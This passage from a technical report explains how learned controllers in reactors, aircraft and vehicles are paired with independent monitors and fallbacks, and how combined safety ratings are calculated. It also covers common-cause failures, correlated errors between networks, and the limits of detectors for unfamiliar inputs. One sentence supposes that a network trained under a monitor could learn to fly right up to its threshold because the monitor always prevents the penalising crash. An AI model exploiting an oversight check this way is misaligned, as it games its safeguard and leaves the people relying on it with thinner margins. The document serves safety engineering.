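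Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that guidance for nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft has converged on independent checks during operation. They work for a company that builds such a system, and they acknowledge that their sources include proposals and research papers as well as formal guidance. Even so, they are right that a network's confidence in its own output cannot replace an independent check, because that confidence shares the network's blind spots.

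### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, has the longest record of any design of this kind. The controller it monitors is a human pilot. During a training flight in May 2016, a student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it up.

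The system continuously simulates its fallback by predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. It compares that path with a map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The designers chose one fixed manoeuvre instead of calculating the best escape each time so that they could verify it in advance and pilots would recognise it.

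Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. In a 1995 study, researchers tested when an intervention would annoy pilots by having them fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The researchers concluded that the system would not interfere if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

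Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in development tests. By the 3/p rule, this would support a failure probability below about 0.002 with 95% confidence, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

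The remaining 2% is about ten times the failure probability that the tests support. One likely reason is that the system is not always active. Its designers disable it during landings, aerial refuelling and flight at very low speeds, and pilots can switch it off. Even a monitor that passes every test gives no protection while it is disabled.

Air forces are still adding the system to more aircraft. It has been on the F-35 since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan plans to fit it to all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

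This record is strong evidence for the monitor and fallback, but weaker evidence about learned controllers. A pilot tries to stay away from the ground and rarely needs the system. A network trained with the monitor switched on could learn to fly right up to the threshold, because the monitor always prevents the crash that would have reduced its reward. The US Air Force has begun testing modified F-16s that AI agents can fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*), and such flights could provide more direct evidence.

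### Trials with learned controllers

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in different ways:

- One uses the aircraft's velocity from GPS.
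- One finds the painted line with ordinary image processing.
- One uses measurements of acceleration, and takes over if the others are unavailable.

The system relies on whichever monitor has the smallest estimated error. If it predicts that the aircraft could leave the runway, it slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

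To test the design, Cofer's team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, so the bad training only made it less useful, which is the main advantage of Simplex. But the team chose the defect in advance and reported no failure rate, so the test cannot support a SIL.

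The monitors are diverse but not completely independent. Glare on the camera could mislead both the network and the image-processing monitor, although it would not affect GPS.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) presents a design for industrial robots. The German research institute developed the design for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. In a simulator, a robot arm had to move a workpiece without hitting a person who entered its workspace in various ways. A component trained with reinforcement learning planned the arm's path. The engineers surrounded this component with what they call an AI Safety Envelope, a set of protective, monitoring and checking measures based on the architectures in TR 5469.

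In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and using all of them together increased it further, which suggests that they address different risks. Availability fell, however, because the envelope sometimes intervened when the AI would have finished the task safely on its own. The institute considers the loss of productivity acceptable, but it does not publish the safety rate. An assessor would need that figure and evidence that the simulated people move like real ones.

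*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) combines a neural controller with a conventional adaptive one under two safety layers with different powers. A heavy wheeled robot with this design followed circular and S-shaped paths. The trial shows that the parts can work together on a real machine, but it was far too short to demonstrate a failure rate.

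Industry interest in independent monitors and fallbacks seems to be growing. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian classification society DNV, argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that industry cannot wait for flawless AI. Agrell recommends independent monitoring and fixed limits, and notes that autonomous ships must already be able to enter a safe state when important functions fail.

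### How the protection can fail

A monitor that was fast enough when new can become too slow. With the worst sensor error and timing, the reactor may already be at 185 °C when the trip acts. If closing the feed then takes more than 7.5 seconds to have an effect, the reactor will pass 200 °C. A technician who checks only that the valve closes could miss the slowdown, so the test should also measure how long the valve takes to close. F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

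Needless trips can also make a plant less safe. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Reactor operators might bypass a trip that kept ruining good batches. Raising the trip's setting would reduce needless trips, but it would use up the margin that protects the vessel.

If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the plant is safe again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out valves. The reactor's trip avoids this by staying closed until an operator resets it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. For the reactor, such a link should run only from the trip to the network, so a fault in the network cannot reach the trip.

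The fallback itself may be unsafe. An aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the path of another. In some reactors, cold feed helps to cool the vessel, so closing the feed would at first make the vessel hotter. A fallback can also act on bad data. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore require Auto GCAS to stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed.

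That precaution leaves the pilot unprotected when such a system fails. Taiwan's lawmakers pressed for faster installation of Auto GCAS after an F-16V disappeared in January 2026, but the air force has said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If that failure had also affected Auto GCAS, the system might not have helped.

A monitor that works as designed can still fail to protect the plant if the plant model is wrong. If a new recipe can heat the reactor by 3 °C a second instead of 2, the trip must act by 182 °C. To allow for the sensor and the time between checks, it should be set at 176 °C, so the existing trip at 180 °C would be too late.

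The filter is vulnerable in the same way. If it assumes the reaction heats the reactor by 1 °C a second when the real figure is 1.3 °C, it will apply too little cooling. The temperature will pass 178 °C and would reach 181 °C, but the trip will shut the reactor down at 180 °C. The plant loses only a batch in this case, because the trip does not depend on the filter's model.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this problem with a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model. The system can switch to the fallback when this estimate becomes too large, even if the plant is still within its normal limits. The fallback is also designed to handle some physical faults. In the reactor, such a monitor might detect that deposits on the cooling surfaces had slowed heat removal.

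### The cost of a verified monitor

Mathematical proofs can be part of the work of building a monitor. Cofer's team used software tools to generate two components from formal specifications, along with proofs of their correctness. One component selected the monitor and the other decided when to slow down or halt. AI that writes proofs could reduce this work, as long as a separate program checks them. It could help most with complicated plants, where engineers may settle for a small recoverable set because they cannot prove a larger one.

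The reactor's trip would gain little, because its logic only compares a temperature with 180 °C. Most of the work is finding the fastest possible temperature rise, measuring the valve's delay, and buying and testing the sensor and valve.

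## Calculating the rating of controller and monitor together

The company has a network, a trip and some evidence about each, and must now work out what it may claim for the two together. The standards have rules for combining levels such as SC 1 and SC 2. Failure probabilities need separate arithmetic. Both calculations depend on how independent the network and the trip really are. (The reactor's numbers remain illustrative.)

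### Combining levels

Part 2 of IEC 61508 lets a developer claim one level more for a combination than for its elements. Clause 7.4.3 allows SC 3 for a pair of SC 2 elements if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one cannot defeat the safety function unless the other has a fault too. Reeve explains that when the elements differ, the calculation starts from the lowest level, so SC 1 and SC 2 together give SC 2. Three elements at SC 2 give only SC 3. According to Microchip, an element may contribute to such an increase only once, so a developer cannot combine SC 1 elements to reach SC 2 and then combine the resulting pairs to reach SC 3.

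Combining two identical devices does not raise the level, because they have the same faults. A developer who claims that the elements are independent must support this with a common-cause analysis showing that they are unlikely to interfere with each other or fail together because of their environment. The higher the SIL, the less likely these events must be. According to IEC (2026), an annex in the third edition of Part 2 also introduces requirements on common-cause failures.

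*Systematic Safety Integrity*, by the process safety consultancy Kenexis, questions this rule and disputes that using diverse devices is enough to make systematic failures unlikely. It notes that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, mentions systematic capability only in a definition and favours qualitative judgement.

A sufficient SC does not determine the SIL on its own either. Reeve suggests that engineers first check the hardware's redundancy, then check the SC, and then add up the PFDs. In one example, the redundancy would allow SIL 4, but the elements' SC limits the subsystem to SIL 3.

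ISO 26262, the car standard, works in the other direction and splits a requirement. Under the definition quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach*, engineers assign redundant safety requirements to sufficiently independent elements, and each may then have a lower ASIL. Part 9 of the standard lets a requirement at ASIL D become two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM (quality management, meaning ordinary development without an ASIL). Engineers keep the original level in parentheses, as in B(D), because some of the work, including integrating the two elements, stays at level D. The targets for random hardware failures do not change.

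In civil aviation, ARP4754B assigns development levels to the "members" whose errors must combine to cause a failure. For a level A system, either one independent member is at A or two are at B, and the others may be lower but not below C. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports an example from an earlier version of the guideline that fits this pattern, in which a level C channel and a level A monitor can make a level A system.

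| Standard | Target | Shared between two members | Carried by one member | Minimum for the other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SC 3 | SC 2 and SC 2 | SC 3 | none |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | B and B, or C and A | D | QM |
| ARP4754B | Level A | B and B | A | C |

### When the network has no rating

If a company's network is unrated, the monitor must meet the whole required level by itself. The extra level in IEC 61508 depends on evidence about both elements. If developers have worked to keep faults out of each, they should rarely both fail at the same moment. Nobody has that evidence for an unrated network, so an assessor must assume that it will eventually give a dangerous command, and then one fault in the monitor is enough to cause an accident. The rule's wording also excludes an unrated network, since N must be 1, 2 or 3, and there is no SC 0 that a good monitor could raise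 to SC 1.

The reactor's trip therefore needs SC 2 for a SIL 2 function, however well the network performs. Better training can lower the demand rate and so relax the trip's target, but it does not raise the pair's SC.

If the company successfully argued that the network meets SC 1, it could in principle combine the network with an SC 1 trip and claim SC 2. This is probably not worthwhile, because the trip's logic is so simple that building it to SC 2 costs little more, and the combination would make the network part of the safety case. It might be worthwhile where the monitor is difficult to build, for example because it has to calculate a complicated recoverable set.

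Aviation is stricter about unrated networks. If a burst vessel counted as catastrophic, the network would need at least level C even with a level A monitor. ASTM's F3269, a practice mainly for drones, is more permissive.

### What a shared sensor does to the numbers

The retrained network causes 0.1 demands a year, and the trip has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³. Suppose that 2% of the network's dangerous errors come from a shared temperature sensor whose fault also blinds the trip. The trip fails on all of these demands and on 0.5% of the others, so its effective PFD is

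0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249

The protection has dropped from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The vessel will burst about once in 400 years, more often than the company's target of once in 2,000.

A better trip hardly helps, as the next table shows.

| Share of demands whose cause also blinds the trip | Effective PFD, trip at 5 × 10⁻³ | Effective PFD, trip at 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.0005 (SIL 3) |
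| 0.1% | 0.006 (SIL 2) | 0.0015 (SIL 2) |
| 0.5% | 0.00998 (SIL 2) | 0.0055 (SIL 2) |
| 2% | 0.0249 (SIL 1) | 0.0205 (SIL 1) |
| 10% | 0.1045 (no SIL) | 0.1005 (no SIL) |

If 2% of demands have a cause that also makes the trip fail, replacing the trip with one ten times as reliable lowers the effective probability of failure on demand by less than a fifth. Even if only one demand in a thousand has such a cause, a SIL 3 trip provides only SIL 2 protection.

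Better training does not help much either. The faulty sensor causes 0.002 demands a year, and every one of them bursts the vessel. If retraining halves the remaining demands, from 0.098 a year to 0.049, the accident rate falls only about 10%, from 0.00249 to 0.00225. Even if the network never made a mistake of its own, the vessel would still burst about once every 500 years. Training could reduce this only by teaching the network to recognise a faulty sensor, perhaps by comparing the sensor's reading with the pressure. Giving the trip its own sensor is simpler, and the benefit is much easier to demonstrate.

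In practice, nobody will know the 2% precisely. Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains a method for quantifying common-cause failures in hardware, but it would not cover an error in a shared simulator.

Engineers can also create a shared cause while trying to improve a system. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft relied on whichever seemed healthier. Both had faults, and the one in control could not transmit its commands.

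A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, but this rule made the alarm depend on the same flawed assessment of the computers' health that had left the wrong one in charge. A reactor designer would make a similar mistake by letting the network suppress the trip whenever it classified its own readings as normal.

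### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the company gives the reactor two separate protection channels, each with a PFD of 10⁻³. Even though they share no sensors, computers or valves, the company can multiply the two figures to get 10⁻⁶ only if a failure of one channel makes a failure of the other no more likely.

Some demands are harder than others, however. Imagine that 1% of runaways are unusually fast. Each channel misses 10% of the fast ones, independently of the other, and none of the rest. Each PFD is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. But the probability that both miss a runaway is

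0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

which is 100 times the product of the PFDs. Once the first channel has missed a runaway, the runaway must be a fast one, so the chance that the second misses it as well is 10% and not 0.1%.

Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

PFD of the pair = PFD of A × PFD of B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the difficulty of a demand for channel A, meaning the probability that a channel developed the way A was would fail on it, and θ_B is the same for channel B. The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 99% of the pair's PFD. It could also be negative, if the demands that are hard for one channel are easy for the other. The pair's PFD would then be lower than the product of the two channels' PFDs.

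Engineers seldom know the covariance, and measuring it requires the testing that the calculation is meant to avoid. By the 3/p rule, they would need three million demands without a joint failure to show that both channels fail together on fewer than one in a million, the same test they would need for the pair as a single system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

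The network and its trip are vulnerable to the same upsets if those the network still fails on after training are also the hardest for the trip to handle.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is sound. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system's target was a PFD of 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and may have no design faults.

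They call a channel of the second type "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails, however long it operates. Assessors cannot be certain that a real channel is perfect, but they can assign a probability to its being imperfect.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B that does not change from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore does not make A any more likely to fail on a particular demand. So

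PFD of the pair ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A has a PFD of 10⁻³ and the probability that B is imperfect is 10⁻², the pair's PFD is at most 10⁻⁵. The 10⁻² means that the assessors are 99% sure B has no fault. If B instead had a PFD of 10⁻², it would fail on one demand in 100, and these might include every demand on which A fails.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can make the plant safe alone, and they share almost no equipment.
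- "Perfect" refers to the actual hazard. A channel that meets a mistaken specification is not perfect.
- The tests that gave A its PFD resembled real demands.
- B has not failed in its final tests. A single failure would end the claim, and the company would have to replace the channel.
- Engineers account for random hardware failures separately.
- The assessors' doubts about A and B are unrelated.

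The last assumption is hard to satisfy. If A fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the hazard, which is also a reason to doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by reserving a probability C for anything that could defeat both channels:

PFD of the pair ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause failure in British civil nuclear systems. The pair's PFD is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

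A later method uses assessors' confidence in each claim instead of C, under the motto "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that A's PFD is below 10⁻³, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻², they can be at least 85% confident that the pair's PFD is below 10⁻⁵. In related work, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" channel (*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*).

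The reactor company could use this result if it added a learned channel that recognises unusual runaways and kept the conventional trip at 180 °C. After 3,000 realistic demands without a failure, it could claim a PFD of 10⁻³ for the learned channel. If assessors were 99% sure that the conventional logic was perfect, design faults would contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the pair's PFD.

That number is inside the SIL 4 band, but the protection would not be SIL 4. If both channels closed the same valve, and the valve stuck on one demand in 500, the PFD would be about 0.002 whatever the logic did. If the plant made the recipe that starts to run away at 165 °C, the conventional trip would certainly be imperfect, so the limit on the pair's PFD would rise to about 10⁻³, the figure for the learned channel alone.

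Further training can lower the total in this formula, but not below C. If the company retrained the learned channel and demonstrated a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the total would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

For a controller that runs continuously behind a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar limit:

rate of dangerous failure ≤ M + F × P

F is the rate of dangerous failures by the controller, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share. For the reactor's network, F is 0.1 a year. If assessors put P at 10⁻³ for the trip's logic, design faults contribute at most F × P = 10⁻⁴ burst vessels a year. This is a fifth of the allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the rest has to cover M and failures of the trip's hardware. The calculation uses only the rate of the network's errors, so they can follow any pattern.

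This makes a possibly perfect monitor well suited to pairing with a neural network, but even a perfect monitor is useful only if it checks the right condition. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

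The monitor had done what its designers specified. How well a condition matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability, not perfection. For the reactor, engineers must estimate separately how often a runaway develops without reaching 180 °C in time for the trip to stop it. They must also count the harm from unnecessary trips, which would not occur without the monitor.

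### Do two networks count as redundancy?

A company might prefer to use a second network, trained from different starting parameters or by a different team, as the backup. Software engineers have long tried something similar with conventional programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the result that most versions agree on. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

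Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

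Students who had never discussed the task made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer rounds its results. More than one missed a possible arrangement of the points when checking whether three points lie on a line. Versions from one university shared faults with versions from the other, and the researchers did not think the specification caused them.

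*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to objections from supporters of N-version programming. The original paper acknowledges that the result comes from a single small program and may not extend to others. However, inexperience does not fully explain the shared faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with other versions.

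*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Redundancy still helped, since a single program failed on 387 cases on average and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131.

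The average hides large differences between groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed on about 416 cases each, slightly worse than the average single program. Someone who picked three programs at random would have about a two-in-three chance of getting a group that never failed and a one-in-three chance of gaining nothing, and would have to test the group to find out which it was.

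Neural networks are at least as likely to share errors. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured this in a driving simulator, counting an error whenever a network missed an object or reported one that was not there.

| Networks | Share of objects that all of them got wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, a close relative | 14.5% |
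| YOLOv8n and FCOS, a different design | 7.8% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |

If the errors were independent, each pair of networks would share only about 3 or 4% of their errors. The close relative repeated roughly three-quarters of YOLOv8n's errors, and FCOS repeated about 40%. A backup that fails 40% of the time it is needed falls far short of SIL 1, which allows 10%. No voting rule could improve on these figures either, because voting cannot correct an error that every network makes. When the researchers instead gave one network images from five cameras, every voting rule they tried scored lower on accuracy than the central camera alone.

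The reactor's task is easier than recognising objects on a road, so the percentages would be different, but the pattern probably carries over. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same housing data and found that all their errors were positively correlated. The errors of two neural networks of similar design were strongly correlated. On images, two convolutional networks made very similar errors, but these were only weakly correlated with the errors of other types of model. Changing the type of model therefore seems to help more than training the same type again.

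Better training could even make the overlap worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of AI models in which errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. A small network for a reactor may behave differently, but the same could plausibly happen, because training tends to remove mistakes peculiar to one network and leave those that come from the data or simulator used to train both. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that faults shared between programs may be more likely to survive testing.

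Two unrated networks therefore do not make a rated pair. If each had SC 1, the company could claim SC 2 for the pair only with a common-cause analysis, which would probably fail if both networks had learned from the same simulator. The company would have a better case if one network used temperatures and the other used pressures, and if separate teams built their simulators from separate experiments. A conventional trip would almost certainly cost less than these measures.

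A second network may still be worth having as part of the ordinary controller. If the two together upset the reactor less often than one alone, the company can measure the lower demand rate from the trip's log and claim it without assuming anything about independence.

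## Handling hazards that no simple monitor can recognise

The reactor's trip can be simple because a thermometer measures the danger directly. Suppose the plant also buys a driverless truck that uses cameras and a neural network to carry drums past workers. The hazard is hitting a person, and no instrument directly measures whether a person is there. A monitor that had to recognise people in camera images might need to be as complex as the network it checks, and just as hard to verify.

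*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and define the hazard formally. It acknowledges that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to a neural network. This lack of an alternative is the most serious objection to relying on architecture, because it applies to most cars, drones and mobile robots.

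### A different sensor with a simpler rule

The truck does not need to recognise people if it stops for everything. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam in front of the truck and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If the truck travels at 1.5 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs

0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.9 m

to stop. The rule is to brake if anything is closer than that, whether it is a worker or a pallet. Scanners made for this purpose commonly carry a SIL 2 rating, so the truck's network may not need one. The protection covers only what the beam can hit. A scanner mounted at shin height will miss a load hanging from a crane.

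The same rule fails on a road. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. There is nearly always something within 75 m, such as a parked car on the outside of a bend, a sign over the road or a plastic bag. A car that braked for all of them would be useless and would cause crashes behind it. To ignore the harmless ones, it has to identify them, which is the original problem.

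Radar-based automatic braking is a compromise. Radar measures distance and speed directly, but a stationary car and a metal sign above the road can return similar echoes, so designers tend to make the system brake hard only when the evidence is strong. The system can prevent many crashes that the learned driver would have caused, but it is not guaranteed to react to every pedestrian.

### Formal driving rules

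Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, defines safe driving in formulas. One of them gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

- v is the speed of the car behind, and w is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
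- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the car in front might brake.

If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the response takes 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 41 m. A short conventional program can check that distance, and engineers can prove that a car which keeps it and brakes as assumed will not run into the one ahead.

The proof assumes that the speeds and positions are correct, but the car gets them from its perception system. If that system reports 25 m/s for the car in front when the true speed is 20 m/s, the safe distance is really 55 m, so the car may be 14 m too close. If it misses the car in front altogether, the program cannot check the distance. Formal rules are useful because they can catch dangerous manoeuvres chosen by a learned driver, but they do not raise the rating of the perception system.

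### Limits on speed and conditions

Lower speed helps with nearly every part of the problem. At 12.5 m/s, the car in the earlier example needs 22 m to stop instead of 75 m. Fewer harmless objects fall within that distance, and a crash does less damage. At walking pace, the truck's rule works again. But slowing down makes a vehicle less useful, and few people want a car that travels at walking pace on a motorway.

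An operator can also exclude the conditions in which the network performs worst. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested found 65% of the people in a large set of road images. It found 58% on rainy nights and only 23% in fog at dawn or dusk, although the fog figure is based on just 22 people. Keeping the car out of fog would help, but the detector still found only 65% in clear daylight. Many of the people it missed were probably small and distant, and a real car would get more chances to detect them as it approached. Even so, no weather restriction would bring this detector close to the performance a safety rating requires.

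A restricted operating domain also needs a monitor to enforce it. According to Dario and colleagues, most such monitors check fixed rules, so engineers can verify and certify them. In their example, a network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The stated domain required clear daylight and no fog, but the data did not record the weather, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude.

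### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unusual inputs but causes more false alarms.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a controller trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The controller reads eight numbers and chooses among four engine commands, so it resembles the reactor's network more than a camera system does. They introduced nine kinds of fault. For each kind, they set each detector's threshold to flag 95% of the faulty time steps, then counted how often it flagged normal ones.

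| Fault | Normal time steps flagged by the best detector |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0% |
| Some readings drop to zero | 0% |
| The craft responds abnormally to every command | 17% |
| The same change, arriving gradually | 49% |
| An engine command sticks | 51% |
| The craft responds abnormally only to the main engine | 76% |
| Readings arrive late | 85% |

A detector with no information would flag about 95%. No detector was best at everything, and the best average across the nine faults was 38%. Smaller faults were harder to find. When the researchers made the abnormal response in the third row much milder, false alarms rose from 17% to 70%.

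Alarms also came late. With its threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms on normal test data, the detector with the best average took a mean of 272 time steps to react, when at most 334 remained. The fastest detector took 49. These results come from one simulated task, so the percentages will not apply to a reactor. But the difficult cases have counterparts there, such as a slow sensor or deposits that gradually weaken the cooling.

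Detectors for images have similar trouble. By a strict standard, Dario and colleagues' runway network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. They added three monitors, one each for the operating domain, unfamiliar images and unusual activity inside the network. The table converts their results into shares of the images the network got wrong and of those it got right.

| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
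|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activity inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch 48% of the errors, but they also discard 41% of all images, and the network is only slightly more reliable on the rest (last column). Discarding images at random would leave the error rate unchanged at 20.2%.

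The simple detector of unfamiliar images measured brightness, saturation and two other properties. It rejected nearly all images with added random noise. On images with a moderate frosted blur, however, the network was wrong 39% of the time and the detector caught less than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

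Better detectors may not solve this, because a network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) criticise researchers who treat unfamiliar inputs as equivalent to dangerous ones. They add that unfamiliar inputs close to the training data are the hardest to detect and can still lead a network to recommend an unsafe action.

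One alternative is to train a monitor to predict the network's mistakes directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for a person detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the share of people found in accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Three ordinary monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs raised it only to about 65%.

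The gain was smaller on images unlike the training data. Across cartoons, sketches, bad weather and three other categories, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather, the category closest to real driving, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, but its results do not support that figure. A monitor trained on known mistakes seems to be weakest on unfamiliar images, where a safety engineer most needs it.

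### What a SIL 2 monitor needs

In low demand mode, a SIL 2 monitor may miss at most one dangerous event in 100. The three runway monitors together missed 52 of every 100 errors. A threshold set to catch 95% of errors would still miss five in 100, which is SIL 1 at best, even if the detector always reacts in time.

A car in traffic has to recognise hazards continuously, so the hourly failure limit applies, which can be stricter than the per-demand limit. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. SIL 2 allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, so the monitor must catch at least 99.9% of the errors.

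| Errors caught | Dangerous failures per hour | Level by failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | none |
| 95% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| 99% | 10⁻⁵ | borderline SIL 1 |
| 99.9% | 10⁻⁶ | borderline SIL 2 |

A SIL sets no limit on false alarms, but passengers won't tolerate many of them. If a car checks ten images a second and 5% of checks cause a false alarm, it will have one every two seconds on average. For the car to have only one in 1,000 hours, the rate would have to fall to one in 36 million checks. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, though not if the same patch of fog triggers all of them.

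Researchers have begun to use stricter tests. *RAPT* (2026), on humanoid robots, measures how many faults a detector catches when false alarms are limited to 0.5% of runs. At that limit, the new detector caught 34 percentage points more faults than the next-best detector. The gap was smaller on the usual score, which averages over all thresholds, so a good average can hide poor performance at the only settings an operator would accept.

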